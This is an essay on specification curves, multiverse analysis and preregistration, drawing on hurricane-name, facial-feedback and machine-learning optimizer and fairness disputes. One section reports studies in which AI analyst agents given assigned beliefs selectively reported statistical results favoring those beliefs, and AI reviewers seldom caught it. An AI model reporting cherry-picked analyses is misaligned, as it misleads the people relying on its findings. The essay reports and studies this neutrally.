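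The method can also support a finding. Simonsohn and colleagues applied it to a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with distinctively Black names received fewer callbacks in all 90 specifications, and significantly fewer in 85. The median difference was 3.1 percentage points, with a p-value below 0.002. But the p-value for all 90 estimates having the same sign was 0.125, for the same reason as in the toy example. A second finding, that a better résumé helped applicants with Black names less, had a p-value of 0.030 for the median estimate but 0.162 for the number of significant results. The result can therefore depend on the summary statistic, which a researcher can choose in advance.

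The published version changed the list of statistics. HBS RCS's *Specification Curve Analysis*, a guide from Harvard Business School, lists them as the median effect, the share of specifications that are significant in the predicted direction, and the average Z-value, which measures how far each estimate is from zero relative to its uncertainty. The guide also found that most available software drew the curve but did not run the joint test.

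The joint test can tolerate some faulty specifications. In a simulation in the 2020 supplement, five regressions each gave a false positive more than 40 percent of the time because the data violated the model's assumptions. When Simonsohn and colleagues combined the five and tested them against resampled data, the false positive rate was about 5 percent, as it should be.

Shuffling assumes that any hurricane could have received any name, but before 1979 no hurricane could have received a male one. Shuffling names across the whole period therefore breaks the link between female names and the deadlier early years, as well as any link between names and deaths. The real curve could then stand out from the shuffled ones just because early storms killed more people. It did not stand out, so this problem probably doesn't threaten the conclusion about hurricanes, but it could easily mislead in a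 case where the real curve did stand out.

### Earlier methods and the multiverse

Economists worried about selective reporting long before 2014. In 1983, Edward Leamer proposed extreme bounds analysis, in which a researcher runs a regression with every possible combination of control variables and accepts a relationship as robust only if it is significant in all of them. Few relationships could pass this test. The résumé finding would fail a similar rule, because 5 of its 90 specifications were not significant. In his 1997 paper *I just ran two million regressions*, Xavier Sala-i-Martin proposed a milder rule that requires a weighted average over all the regressions to be significant.

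Both economists varied only the control variables, but Simonsohn and colleagues vary every step from the raw data to the estimate. They argue that adding or removing a control variable often changes what a result means, while changing the rule for outliers usually does not.

The psychologist Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced multiverse analysis in 2016. They reanalyzed research on whether fertility affects women's religiosity and political attitudes, and reported the results across the defensible ways of preparing the data to describe how much the results varied. FORRT's glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis* cites two differences between the methods: a multiverse is typically shown as a histogram and a grid of tiles, and a specification curve adds inferential statistics. In the toy example, Steegen's approach would stop at the table of eight estimates, and a reader might well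 be impressed that all of them were positive.

In an ordinary preregistration, researchers must choose one of several valid analyses blindly, and if those analyses disagree, the conclusion depends on that guess. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore suggest registering the whole specification curve. Nettle, in a guide to data analysis, prefers to register one primary analysis, present it first, and then use the curve to show how much the conclusion depends on it. He freely adds specifications that he or referees think of later, provided he labels them, but is very reluctant to change the primary analysis because the temptation to switch to one with a significant result is too strong.

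### Choices that do not belong in the same curve

The main objection to these methods comes from the psychologists Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad, who argued that many multiverses mix different kinds of choices. Two options are equivalent if they estimate the same quantity and nothing known beforehand makes either one better. They are non-equivalent if one is a worse measure or a worse model, or if they answer different questions. The choice is uncertain if researchers don't know enough to say whether the options are equivalent. Only choices between equivalent options are arbitrary in the sense that a multiverse requires.

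The hurricane list contains examples of each kind of choice. Using a storm's wind speed or its official category is nearly equivalent, because the category is based on wind speed. Whether damage should enter in dollars or as a logarithm is probably uncertain. Asking whether names matter more in destructive storms, rather than in all storms, changes the question. The option to ignore the year is hard to defend, because every early storm had a female name and early storms were deadlier. Simonsohn and colleagues included it partly because they treated the names as randomly assigned.

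Mixing these choices can hide a real effect. Suppose someone adds nine specifications to the toy example that use a badly recorded death count, and each gives an estimate of zero. The median of all seventeen is then zero, even though the original eight have not changed. The joint test would still rarely give a false positive, but it would be much worse at detecting a true effect.

Mixing can also make a false effect look robust. If names had no influence but early storms were deadlier, specifications that ignored the year would all tend to show female names as more dangerous. Adding more of these specifications would raise the median and the share of significant results. The shuffled data would not reveal the mistake, because shuffling removes the connection between names and years.

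Short and colleagues address the same problem by distinguishing defensible specifications from equivalent ones. This problem also arose with the prompts in the shutdown dispute.

Simonsohn and colleagues had conceded that experts will draw up different lists of specifications and that no algorithm can do it for them. They still thought the curve could help explain why researchers disagree. If two researchers largely agree on the list but publish opposite results, the curve shows that the conflict came from selective reporting. If their lists barely overlap, they need to argue about theory, because more analysis of the same data will not help.

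### What a multiverse tells a reader

In *What a multiverse good for anyway?* (February 2026), Jessica Hullman discussed a paper she had written with Julia Rohrer and Andrew Gelman. She recalled that Gelman, one of the inventors of multiverse analysis, once said they had not expected people to actually start doing it.

Their paper distinguishes three uses of a multiverse. It works best for reflection and critique, where the aim is only to show that the results could have come out differently. Here a researcher may even want to include analyses that answer different questions, since their variety shows how vague the original claim was. Researchers can also use a multiverse to persuade, as Rohrer and colleagues did to show how consistently birth order fails to predict personality. But it will not persuade someone who disagrees about which variations belong in it. The most ambitious use is to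 draw a conclusion from the whole set, which fails if the analyses do not all estimate the same quantity.

Hullman warns against reading the share of specifications that agree as the probability that a claim is true. If 90 percent of the analyses find an effect, the list may just contain many variants of one approach. She also sees no reason why researchers who cannot agree on a single analysis should find it easier to agree on a multiverse, which involves more choices.

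The hurricane curve gave a fairly good answer to critics who objected to the handling of outliers or the regression model after seeing the result, because it varied both. Simonsohn and colleagues considered varying which storms to study but decided against it because most studies cannot easily extend their data. According to Full Fact's *Storms with female names are not 'more deadly' because people underestimate them*, later researchers objected to the choice of storms, among other choices. The original study had left out tropical storms, hurricanes that never made landfall and deaths outside the United States. It had also counted Sandy, a name that many men have, as strongly feminine. With a more representative set of storms, the later researchers found no difference between male and female names. In this case the later criticism and the curve both counted against the original finding, but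 they could have disagreed.

Critics also have researcher degrees of freedom. Bryan and colleagues (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, used specification curves to argue that people who repeat a study can make a real effect disappear through their analysis choices. It is therefore fair to ask both the original researchers and their critics for a specification curve.

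### AI analysts with opposing beliefs

Hullman observes that an AI agent can now identify the analysis choices in a published paper and produce a multiverse with almost no effort. Two 2026 studies examine what happens when such agents make the analysis choices themselves.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents datasets on four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief on one side of the dispute and told it to analyze the data rigorously, but they did not tell any agent to reach a particular result. Each agent tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the hundred to report. The study used twenty agents for each belief on each question.

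The agents reported results that favored their assigned beliefs. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72 percent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analyzed the same survey. When Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to remove any connection between immigration and welfare attitudes, a smaller gap remained, so the choice of analysis alone can produce a disagreement.

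Because the software logged every model, the study could show where the gap came from. In the first round, the two sides got nearly identical results. Their results diverged as each side decided what to try next, and the gap widened when each chose to report a result that suited its beliefs. Two agents saw almost the same negative estimate for immigration. The one with anti-immigration beliefs took it as a finding, while the one with pro-immigration beliefs added controls because it suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimate. Both responses are sensible, but a reader of the final report would see only one.

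Methodological review did little to expose this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86 percent). A majority of human reviewers passed 31 of 40 sampled reports, although individual reviewers agreed only modestly with one another. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a weaker influence of belief. They ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets with four language models, and an AI auditor approved 67 percent. Agents told that the hypothesis was plausible supported it only modestly more often than agents told it was implausible. Agents explicitly encouraged to search for a supporting result supported it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than those told it was implausible. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs by agents given this encouragement, but less than a quarter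 of the others.

The long search in Miao and colleagues' study may explain this. Agents had to try a hundred models, and their assigned beliefs had made little difference after the first ten. If so, an assigned belief has the most effect when an analyst has many results to choose from. Bertran and colleagues also specified exactly which quantity to estimate, but this is a less likely explanation because Miao and colleagues still found a gap when they did the same in a follow-up.

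Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, a measure of how selective a reported result is. Agents generate many plausible analyses of the same data, and the m-value is the share of them that would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. Among the human analyses of immigration, 13.5 percent fell in the most extreme 5 percent of this distribution, nearly three times the share expected without selection. Like a specification curve, however, the m-value depends on which analyses are considered plausible, in this case by the agents.

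Lists written in advance also miss some choices. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, note that about a third of the choices Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work did not fit their prepared categories. *ForkSCOPE* also cites a study of human research teams in which the choices the organizers had identified explained only 2.6 percent of the variation in results. Balaji and colleagues' system extracts the choices from the agents' code and groups the alternatives. A person then decides which alternatives are acceptable, using a display that does not show how any single option would change the result. Heyman and colleagues (2025) proposed having independent raters judge which options are equivalent. Under either procedure, people could judge an option before they knew which conclusion it would favor.

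## Facial feedback: a registered replication and an objection raised afterwards

The critics of the hurricane study could test their objections on existing records. Testing an objection to how an experiment was carried out usually requires running the experiment again. Psychologists did this several times in a dispute over whether people's facial expressions affect how they feel.

The idea that they do is called the facial feedback hypothesis. By the 1980s, experimenters had often found that people who were asked to smile reported feeling happier, but anyone told to smile can guess what the experimenter expects. The psychologist James Laird tried to hide his purpose with fake electrodes, and almost a fifth of his participants still worked out that their expressions were meant to affect their emotions, according to Engber (2016), in *Can smiling make you happier?*

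In 1988, Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Sabine Stepper published an experiment that better disguised its purpose. They told 92 students that they were studying how people with disabilities might learn to write, and had some of them hold a pen in their mouths. Holding it between the teeth produces something like a smile, while holding it between the lips prevents one. The students then used the pen to rate four cartoons from 0 to 9. The average rating was 5.14 with the pen between the teeth and 4.32 with it between the lips, a difference of 0.82 points. Strack (2017) later explained in *From Data to Truth in Psychological Science* that the researchers wanted to know whether an expression can influence feelings directly, or only because people notice that they are smiling and infer that they are happy.

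The experiment became a textbook example, although its evidence was modest. Replication Index (2018), a blog critical of research practices in psychology, points out that the result was significant only by a lenient standard. That result came from asking students how funny the cartoons were. In a second experiment, the students rated both how funny the cartoons were and how amused they felt. Those with the pen between their teeth felt about a point more amused but rated the cartoons slightly less funny. Strack told Engber that he had expected the added question about amusement to change the funniness ratings.

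### The replication and what Strack knew beforehand

In 2013, psychologists who doubted much of their field's research were looking for a famous finding to test in many laboratories at once. Strack volunteered the pen study, confident that it would replicate. In *Registered Replication Report*, Wagenmakers, Beek and colleagues (2016) describe the replication, in which seventeen laboratories followed the same public protocol and analyzed ratings from 1,894 participants. The team wrote the analysis code and the wording for different possible outcomes before looking at the data.

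The pooled difference was 0.03 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.16. Nine laboratories found a difference in the predicted direction and eight found the opposite. No laboratory found a difference as large as 0.82.

In a commentary published with the report, Strack blamed several features of the setup. He argued that psychology students probably knew about the pen study and that cartoons from the 1980s might no longer work the same way. He also objected to the laboratories filming participants to check how they held the pen. A camera, he wrote, makes people focus on themselves, which may interfere with their internal experiences and suppress their emotional responses.

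Strack supplied the original materials and commented on early versions of the plan, but he declined to review the final protocol and suggested other experts. One expert, Ursula Hess, reviewed it in detail and strongly recommended the camera, according to *Musings on Preregistration*, a Bayesian Spectacles post by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau. Both were members of the replication team. It is unclear whether Strack knew about the camera before the results came out. He told Engber that he had raised his complaint about the cartoons at the very start and that the team had ignored it. The team did ask 120 students to rate 21 cartoons beforehand, and chose four that the students found moderately funny.

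Hess had recommended the camera because holding the pen incorrectly could mask a real effect. Wagenmakers and Gronau note that if the team had left the camera out, Strack could have objected that nobody had checked how participants held the pen. No single setup could have satisfied both objections. Registration committed the 17 laboratories to their protocol, but Strack had never approved the final version and remained free to criticize it.

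Strack's other evidence was weak. Three laboratories had not recruited from psychology courses, and their average effect was 0.16 standard deviations, compared with −0.03 in the other fourteen. Strack made this comparison after seeing the results, and Replication Index calculates that the three laboratories' combined effect was not significantly different from zero. Strack also asked what distinguished the nine laboratories with positive results from the eight with negative ones. But a nine-to-eight split is what chance would produce if the pen had no effect, and Wagenmakers and colleagues found no sign that results varied between laboratories by more than chance.

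Strack had some reason to suspect the replication's setup before doubting the effect, since he knew of at least 20 recent publications that reported it. Wagenmakers and Gronau answered that journals rarely publish failures and that few of the successes were direct repetitions of the original experiment. In his 2017 essay, Strack argued that researchers learn little from a failed replication unless it shows that an effect occurs under one condition and not under another. Wagenmakers and colleagues had similarly asked anyone who blamed a difference in procedure to show, ideally in a preregistered experiment, that the difference changed the result.

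### Turning the camera into a variable

Noah, Schul and Mayo (2018) ran such an experiment in *When Both the Original Study and Its Failed Replication Are Correct*. They followed the replication protocol with 200 participants, but put a camera in front of only half of them. The camera was there to make people feel observed and did not record anything. After exclusions, 166 participants remained.

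| Setup | Pen between teeth | Pen between lips | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camera | 5.75 | 4.92 | 0.83 |
| Camera | 5.21 | 5.15 | 0.06 |

The two differences are close to those of 1988 and 2016. Only the first was statistically significant, but that does not establish that the camera mattered. Strack's objection implies that the effect is larger without a camera than with one, so the test of it is the gap between the two differences, which is 0.77 points. The gap's 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published test, runs from about −0.2 to 1.7, so the camera could have eliminated a large effect or had no influence.

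The experiment was too small to measure the gap more precisely. Noah and colleagues had calculated that they would need more than 120 participants in each of the four groups to detect it, but they had 40 to 43. They had matched the sample size of the replication's laboratories, which was enough to look for the pen effect itself. Their Bayes factor for the gap, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, was about 2.2. A reader who began with even odds on the camera explanation would therefore end up about 68 percent confident in it.

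The two sides then disagreed about what the 2018 registration had specified. The registered prediction was that the pen effect would appear without a camera and would be weaker or absent with one. The only registered test compared the effect between the two conditions. Wagenmakers and Gronau said that this test had failed, with a p-value above 0.10, and that the published conclusion depended on separate, unregistered tests within each condition. In a reply below their post, Noah and colleagues said that both predictions had been clear from the start. They also defended a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction and gave a p-value of 0.051. In an exploratory analysis, they included the cartoons that participants said they had not understood, and the p-value fell to 0.026. Even with a public plan, the strength of the evidence depended on how people read the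 plan and scored the cartoons.

Other evidence suggests that filming does not generally prevent facial feedback. A later meta-analysis combined 286 results from 137 studies that changed people's expressions in various ways. It found a small average effect both in studies that openly filmed participants and in those that did not. However, the individual results varied a great deal, so filming could still matter for the pen task.

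Wagenmakers and Gronau still thought the pen effect was probably not real, with or without a camera. But after 2018 the disagreement was about a number that a larger experiment could estimate more precisely.

### Several procedures agreed on in advance

The next large study was an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a test together and state their predictions beforehand. Daniel Kahneman, the best-known advocate of such collaborations, had also urged psychologists in 2013 to volunteer their findings for replication.

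*A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis* (Coles, March and colleagues, 2022) is a registered report by the Many Smiles Collaboration, which included supporters of the hypothesis, critics and people without strong beliefs. Strack was a co-author. The group first asked under what conditions facial feedback should appear most reliably if it exists. They agreed that people who pose a happy expression should report more happiness than people who pose a neutral one.

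The collaboration chose two procedures to test this, then added the pen task after referees commented on the plan. Each participant used one procedure to make a happy expression and a neutral one, holding each for five seconds and then rating their happiness from 1 to 7. Nobody filmed them. The collaboration recruited 3,878 people in 19 countries, but the main analysis used only the 1,504 who passed strict checks, including a check that they showed no awareness of the hypothesis.

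| Procedure for the happy expression | Increase in happiness over the neutral expression | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a photograph of a smiling actor | 0.49 | 0.36 to 0.61 |
| Moving particular facial muscles as instructed | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.56 |
| Holding a pen between the teeth | 0.04 | −0.07 to 0.15 |

The first two procedures produced clear effects, about as large as the effect of looking at pleasant pictures. The pen task produced none in the main analysis, even without a camera. When Coles and colleagues relaxed their criteria for including participants, the pen effect rose to 0.14 points and became highly significant. The looser criteria probably admitted people who had guessed the purpose of the study, and such people generally showed larger effects. The group had preregistered this analysis as a less stringent test, which made it hard to present as the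 main result.

The larger effects among people who had guessed the purpose also fit poorly with one of Strack's objections to the 2016 replication, that it may have found no effect because its participants included psychology students who knew about the research. If knowing about the research increases the effect, it is unlikely to explain why the replication found none.

The group's own prediction that all three procedures would work about equally well also failed. They suggested afterwards that biting a pen may activate muscles not used in smiling, and participants did report that the pen produced the least genuine expression. This explanation is post hoc, but researchers can test it by measuring muscle activity or finding a better way to hold the pen.

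Because the group ran all three tasks, readers can see that the general hypothesis survived and that the famous pen task was probably a poor test of it. If the group had run only the pen task, supporters could have blamed the pen for the null result, and critics could have taken it as evidence against facial feedback, as in 2016. If it had run only the photograph task, critics could have objected that participants knew they were smiling. A critic would now have to find separate faults in the two successful tasks, or one fault that affected both but not the pen task.

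The results do not answer the question that Strack and his colleagues asked in 1988. People who copy a smile or follow instructions to move their cheeks may well notice what their face is doing and infer that they are happy. The pen task, which was meant to exclude this inference, had no clear effect. It also differed from the original task. Participants did it online, held the expression briefly and rated their happiness afterwards, whereas the 1988 participants rated cartoons with the pen still in their mouths. Someone who believes in the original pen effect can therefore still defend it. *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces* reports a later experiment in which people holding a pen between their teeth rated happy faces more positively, but not neutral or angry ones.

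### Predictions endorsed by rival theorists

The Cogitate Consortium organized a more formal agreement between defenders of two theories of consciousness and published the resulting experiment in *Nature* in 2025. Integrated information theory locates consciousness mainly in a network at the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays an important role. Proponents of both theories helped design the experiment and register the predictions and how to interpret the possible outcomes. Laboratories committed to neither theory recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images for different lengths of time.

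| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | At the back of the brain: found | Also in the prefrontal cortex: found for the category of an image, but not for some other features |
| How does activity change while the image is visible? | It lasts as long as the image: found | It surges when the image appears and again when it disappears: the second surge was generally missing |
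| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back of the brain, for as long as the image lasts: not found | Frontal and visual areas, briefly: found |

Neither theory passed every test, but both groups kept their theories. Defenders of integrated information theory argued that the electrodes might have covered too little of the relevant areas to detect the synchronization. Defenders of the workspace theory suggested that participants might have stopped attending to an image before it disappeared. Strack had made the same kind of post hoc objection. But because the theorists had endorsed the predictions, they could not easily deny that their theories implied them. They had to blame the measurements or the participants' attention, and later experiments can check both.

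After the consortium presented its first results in 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiment had tested predictions that did not follow from the theory's core ideas, so confirming them did little to support it. The signatories had more freedom to object because, unlike the theory's proponents, they had not accepted those predictions.

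## Optimiser comparisons: early multiverse analysis and preregistration in machine learning

Just as Strack blamed a camera for the failed replication of his pen study, machine learning researchers who doubt a result often blame the hyperparameters, the settings chosen before a neural network starts training. An early multiverse analysis in machine learning examined one such dispute, about how best to train a network.

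A network learns by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, to reduce its errors on training examples. An optimizer is the rule for making each adjustment. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small batch of examples to calculate the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the error. SGD then moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam also scale the step separately for each weight, based on the size of its recent gradients.

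By 2017, Adam was the default optimizer in many software frameworks. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) argued that adaptive optimizers such as Adam produce networks that do worse on new data, even when they fit the training data equally well. They built a simple classification problem in which SGD makes no mistakes on new examples while an adaptive optimizer puts every new example in the same category. They then trained networks on four realistic tasks, including image recognition and parsing sentences, and SGD did better on held-out data in all four.

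The result of an optimizer comparison depends on how carefully the researchers tune each optimizer. Wilson and colleagues tried five initial learning rates for each one, and extended the range if the best rate was at either end. They also tuned how the rate fell during training. They left the other settings at their defaults because the initial rate and its decay had mattered most.

### Objections to the search

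*On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019), by Dami Choi and colleagues, argues that a search like this can decide the winner. Adam's formula shows why. Write α for the learning rate, m for a running average of a weight's recent gradients and v for a running average of their squares. At each step, Adam changes the weight by

α × m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Researchers usually leave ε alone. But if they make it much larger than √v, the denominator is nearly constant, and Adam takes almost the same steps as SGD with momentum, a common version of SGD that also combines recent gradients. SGD with momentum is therefore close to a special case of Adam, and someone who tunes Adam thoroughly enough should do at least as well with it. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, more general optimizers never did worse than their special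 cases, and changing the tuning procedure could easily change the rankings. When they and a second team repeated the 2017 image recognition experiment and tuned ε as well, SGD's advantage disappeared.

A defender of the 2017 result could answer that hardly anyone tunes ε, so a comparison at its default is closer to practice. The two sides would then be asking different questions, one about how the optimizers perform with typical tuning and the other about the best each can do. *How much progress have we made in neural network training?* (2020) proposes measuring how long a user takes to reach the best model, including tuning time.

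*Dissecting Adam* (2017) disputes Wilson and colleagues' explanation rather than their search. Popular adaptive optimizers scale the step for each weight, but their steps also depend heavily on the sign of each gradient. The paper describes an adaptive optimizer without this strong dependence on sign, and the argument from the constructed problem does not apply to it. If the paper is right, Wilson and colleagues may have attributed a real weakness to the wrong feature.

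### Mapping the settings

The replications that tuned ε showed that Adam can match SGD under some settings, which refutes a claim that SGD always performs better. They did not show how common those settings are. In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) set out to find the settings under which each claim holds.

A learning rate can take any value in a range, so researchers cannot run every specification as Simonsohn and colleagues did for the hurricanes. Bell and colleagues ran a sample and used a Gaussian process to predict the rest. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the result at an untried setting from the results at similar settings, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Used this way, it is a surrogate model, a cheap substitute for runs that nobody has carried out. The procedure has four steps:

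1. Choose a search space, which is the range of reasonable settings, and an outcome to measure. Run a first sample of settings spread evenly across the space.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to the results.
3. Find the untried settings that would most reduce the uncertainty of the whole map, and run a batch of them.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results answer the question clearly enough.

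An invented example with one choice, the learning rate, shows how the second and third steps work. Suppose SGD beat Adam by 1 percentage point at a learning rate of 0.001 and by 2 points at 0.1. Before these results are included, the Gaussian process has a mean difference of 0 and a variance of 1 at every rate. The similarity between two learning rates is e^(−d²/2), where d is the number of tenfold steps between them, so it is 0.61 at one step and 0.14 at two. Let K be the table of similarities among the completed runs, k the list of similarities between a new setting and those runs, and y the list of results. If the runs have no random noise, the prediction is kᵀK⁻¹y and its variance is 1 − kᵀK⁻¹k. At a rate of 0.01, each known result has a weight of 0.53, and the predicted advantage for SGD is 1.6 points.

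| Learning rate | SGD's advantage in points | Variance | Total variance that a run here would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.5 (predicted) | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 0.001 | 1 (observed) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.6 (predicted) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 2 (observed) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 (predicted) | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The next run should therefore be at one end of the range, where the model's predictions are least certain. A program searching for SGD's largest advantage might instead try 0.01, where the prediction is the highest of the three.

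Machine learning researchers already used Gaussian processes to find the best hyperparameters automatically, as in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Snoek, Larochelle and Adams, 2012). Bell and colleagues compared this kind of search with one that aims to reduce uncertainty, using a small classifier with two hyperparameters. After the same number of runs, both searches had found values with similar accuracy. The search for the best result suggested a single good region, but the search that reduced uncertainty showed that this region was part of a long plateau of equally good values.

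### What the maps settled

To examine the optimizer dispute, Bell and colleagues varied the learning rate from 0.0001 to 1 and ε from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴. They ran three batches of 32 settings with one type of network on image recognition, one of the four tasks from 2017. SGD with momentum did better across a wide middle range of learning rates. Adam did better below about 0.001 and perhaps at very high rates, where the estimates were less certain. The learning rate explained about 99 percent of the variation in the performance gap between the optimizers, and ε explained almost none.

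The map shows that neither optimizer performs better everywhere, but it does not quite test the original claim. Bell and colleagues gave both optimizers the same learning rate at each point, whereas Wilson and colleagues had tuned each one separately. An optimizer could perform worse at most shared learning rates and still perform better when each uses its best one. Bell and colleagues suggested that the choice of optimizer may matter little once the learning rate is appropriate.

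Bell and colleagues' range for ε also left out most of the settings that Adam's defenders had in mind. With a large ε and their other settings, Adam behaves like SGD with momentum at a learning rate of about 0.1 × α/ε. The smallest α and the largest ε in the search space were both 10⁻⁴, which gives a rate of about 0.1, and every other combination gives a higher one. Adam could therefore behave like well-tuned SGD in at most one corner of the search space. Bell and colleagues acknowledged that a much more extensive search might find some benefit from tuning ε, but expected any benefit to be modest.

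Their second case concerned batch size, the number of examples a network processes before each adjustment to its weights. Many researchers had reported that networks trained with large batches generalize worse. Others had found that the problem went away if they raised the learning rate along with the batch size. Bell and colleagues varied the learning rate and the batch size, from 16 to 8,192 examples, across three types of network and three image datasets.

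Of 224 training runs, 9 failed to converge and another 115 did not reach 99 percent accuracy on the training data, so the main analysis used the remaining 100. Of these, 22 were on the Tiny ImageNet dataset, where no network got more than 1 percent of the test images right. The useful evidence therefore came from the other 78 runs, on two closely related datasets. On both, accuracy held up as batches grew, provided the learning rate grew too. Bell and colleagues concluded that there was no consistent evidence of a large-batch problem once they accounted for the learning rate.

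The statistical support for this conclusion is weaker than the map suggests. The procedure is supposed to continue until a Bayes factor clearly shows whether the effect of batch size depends on the learning rate. The final Bayes factor favored such a dependence by only 1.7 to 1, or 2.9 to 1 without Tiny ImageNet. Starting from even odds, this corresponds to a probability of about 63 or 75 percent. The search space also left out the rule for when to stop training and the choice of evaluation metric. Earlier work had identified both as major reasons for the conflicting findings, so critics could still blame either one.

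The paper's experiments took 1,138 GPU hours in total and cost about $775. A surrogate saves money because nearby learning rates tend to give similar results. Prompts are harder to map this way because nobody knows in advance which wordings will have similar effects. In Mizrahi and colleagues' tests, replacing a single word changed a model's average performance by more than a quarter. Bell and colleagues handled unordered options such as datasets by estimating how strongly the options' results were correlated, but this requires runs with every option.

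### One model, 28 fairness scores

Bell and colleagues varied how they trained each network. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, also varied how they evaluated a finished model. They trained models to predict which low-income Americans had public health insurance, and checked whether the predictions were equally good for different racial groups. They compared the groups on two rates, the share of insured people the model correctly identifies and the share of uninsured people it wrongly counts as insured. The score is the larger of the two gaps between groups, so 0 means both rates are equal across groups and 1 is the worst possible result.

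Nine design decisions gave 61,440 combinations, and the scores covered the full range from 0 to 1. The most influential decision, which researchers rarely discuss, was whether to balance the training and test data by outcome, race, both or neither. It accounted for 37.5 percent of the variation by itself, and its interaction with the cutoff for classifying someone as insured accounted for another 31 percent.

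Simson and colleagues then evaluated every model in 28 ways without changing its predictions. They varied how they grouped people by race, whether they left out small groups, and which part of the population they tested. For 94.5 percent of the models, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.9. One model, chosen because its variation was typical, scored 0.638 under the original evaluation and 0, the best possible score, under another.

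This shows how much a dishonest evaluator could hide, but honest evaluators would disagree less than this suggests. Some of the 28 evaluations test only people in Los Angeles or leave out racial minorities, and Simson and colleagues strongly discourage such exclusions. The smallest racial group also made up only about 0.01 percent of the data. When an evaluation compares every group separately and reports the largest gap, a few mistakes in a group that small can push the score close to 1.

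Simson and colleagues ran the full set of models, then tested whether a smaller sample would have been enough. Using a random 1 percent of the results, about 600 models, they could identify the most important decisions almost perfectly, but they ranked the minor ones poorly. Researchers who want to know which choices matter most may therefore be able to use a simple random sample, even without a surrogate model.

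### The workshops that reviewed plans before results

While Bell and colleagues were adapting multiverse analysis, another group was trying out preregistration. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, the group organized workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2020 and 2021. In *The pre-registration experiment*, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) complained that the field rewarded papers for beating the best existing score, so researchers left out their failures and other groups wasted time repeating them.

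The workshops treated papers as registered reports, and referees judged each proposal on the argument for its idea and the design of its experiment. According to *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the 2021 workshop's website, proposals could be up to five pages long, and referees had about a week for their first reviews. Authors learned the decision in October 2021 and had until May 2022 to submit their results. A second review then checked only whether they had made a good-faith attempt to carry out the plan, so a negative result was not grounds for rejection.

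The 2020 workshop led to 23 papers with results, according to PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*. The number of accepted proposals that year is less clear, but seven of the eight presented as talks became published papers. In 2021, the workshop accepted ten proposals, but only three appear with results in *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual* (2021), a listing in the computer science bibliography dblp, even though the workshop had promised to publish negative results. Some of the other seven teams may have missed the deadline or published elsewhere, which non-archival proposals like these normally allow, rather than abandoned their experiments.

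The format was harder for authors, who had to persuade referees with theory or earlier evidence instead of results, and for referees, who could not fall back on comparing scores. The organizers told authors to read a tutorial first because the structure would be unfamiliar, and in 2021 they held a panel on the previous year's experience. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) also note the difficulty of finding qualified referees for every plan, and prefer ordinary preregistration, which needs only a third party to time-stamp a document.

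### Registering a predictive model in two stages

People who build predictive models cannot specify everything in advance because they have to try many models before choosing one. Hofman and colleagues therefore split preregistration into two parts. Before training, researchers record what they will predict, from which data, and how they will measure success. After choosing a model but before testing it on held-out data, they record the final model, any changes to the first plan, and whether they have already looked at the test data.

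Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use this template while predicting teenage depression from survey data. The students had 90 minutes and could choose among 12 survey questions as the outcome. Several treated the first form as a list of options and had to be reminded to commit to one. One student registered a method for filling in missing answers, came to prefer another during training, but kept to the registered method.

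The students then imagined that their model had scored worse than expected on the test data. Three said they would keep to the plan, while the other three described changes that would have meant reusing the test data. Two of those three also saw benefits in preregistration. One short session with six students cannot show how common this is, but clearly not all of them learned from the template why a test set should be used only once.

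### Where test sets and shared code are enough

Machine learning researchers can reply that they already have good safeguards. They test models on data not used in training, and they often publish their code, so others can check the result.

This reply is most convincing for public benchmarks. The organizer of a benchmark competition limits what competitors can adjust by fixing the task and the metric and keeping the test answers secret. A losing team also can't complain about the metric as easily, since it accepted the metric before seeing the scores. Hofman and colleagues agree that researchers have less freedom on a standardized task. They also expect preregistration to matter less for models in daily use, because new data will eventually expose a model that was fitted too closely to its test set.

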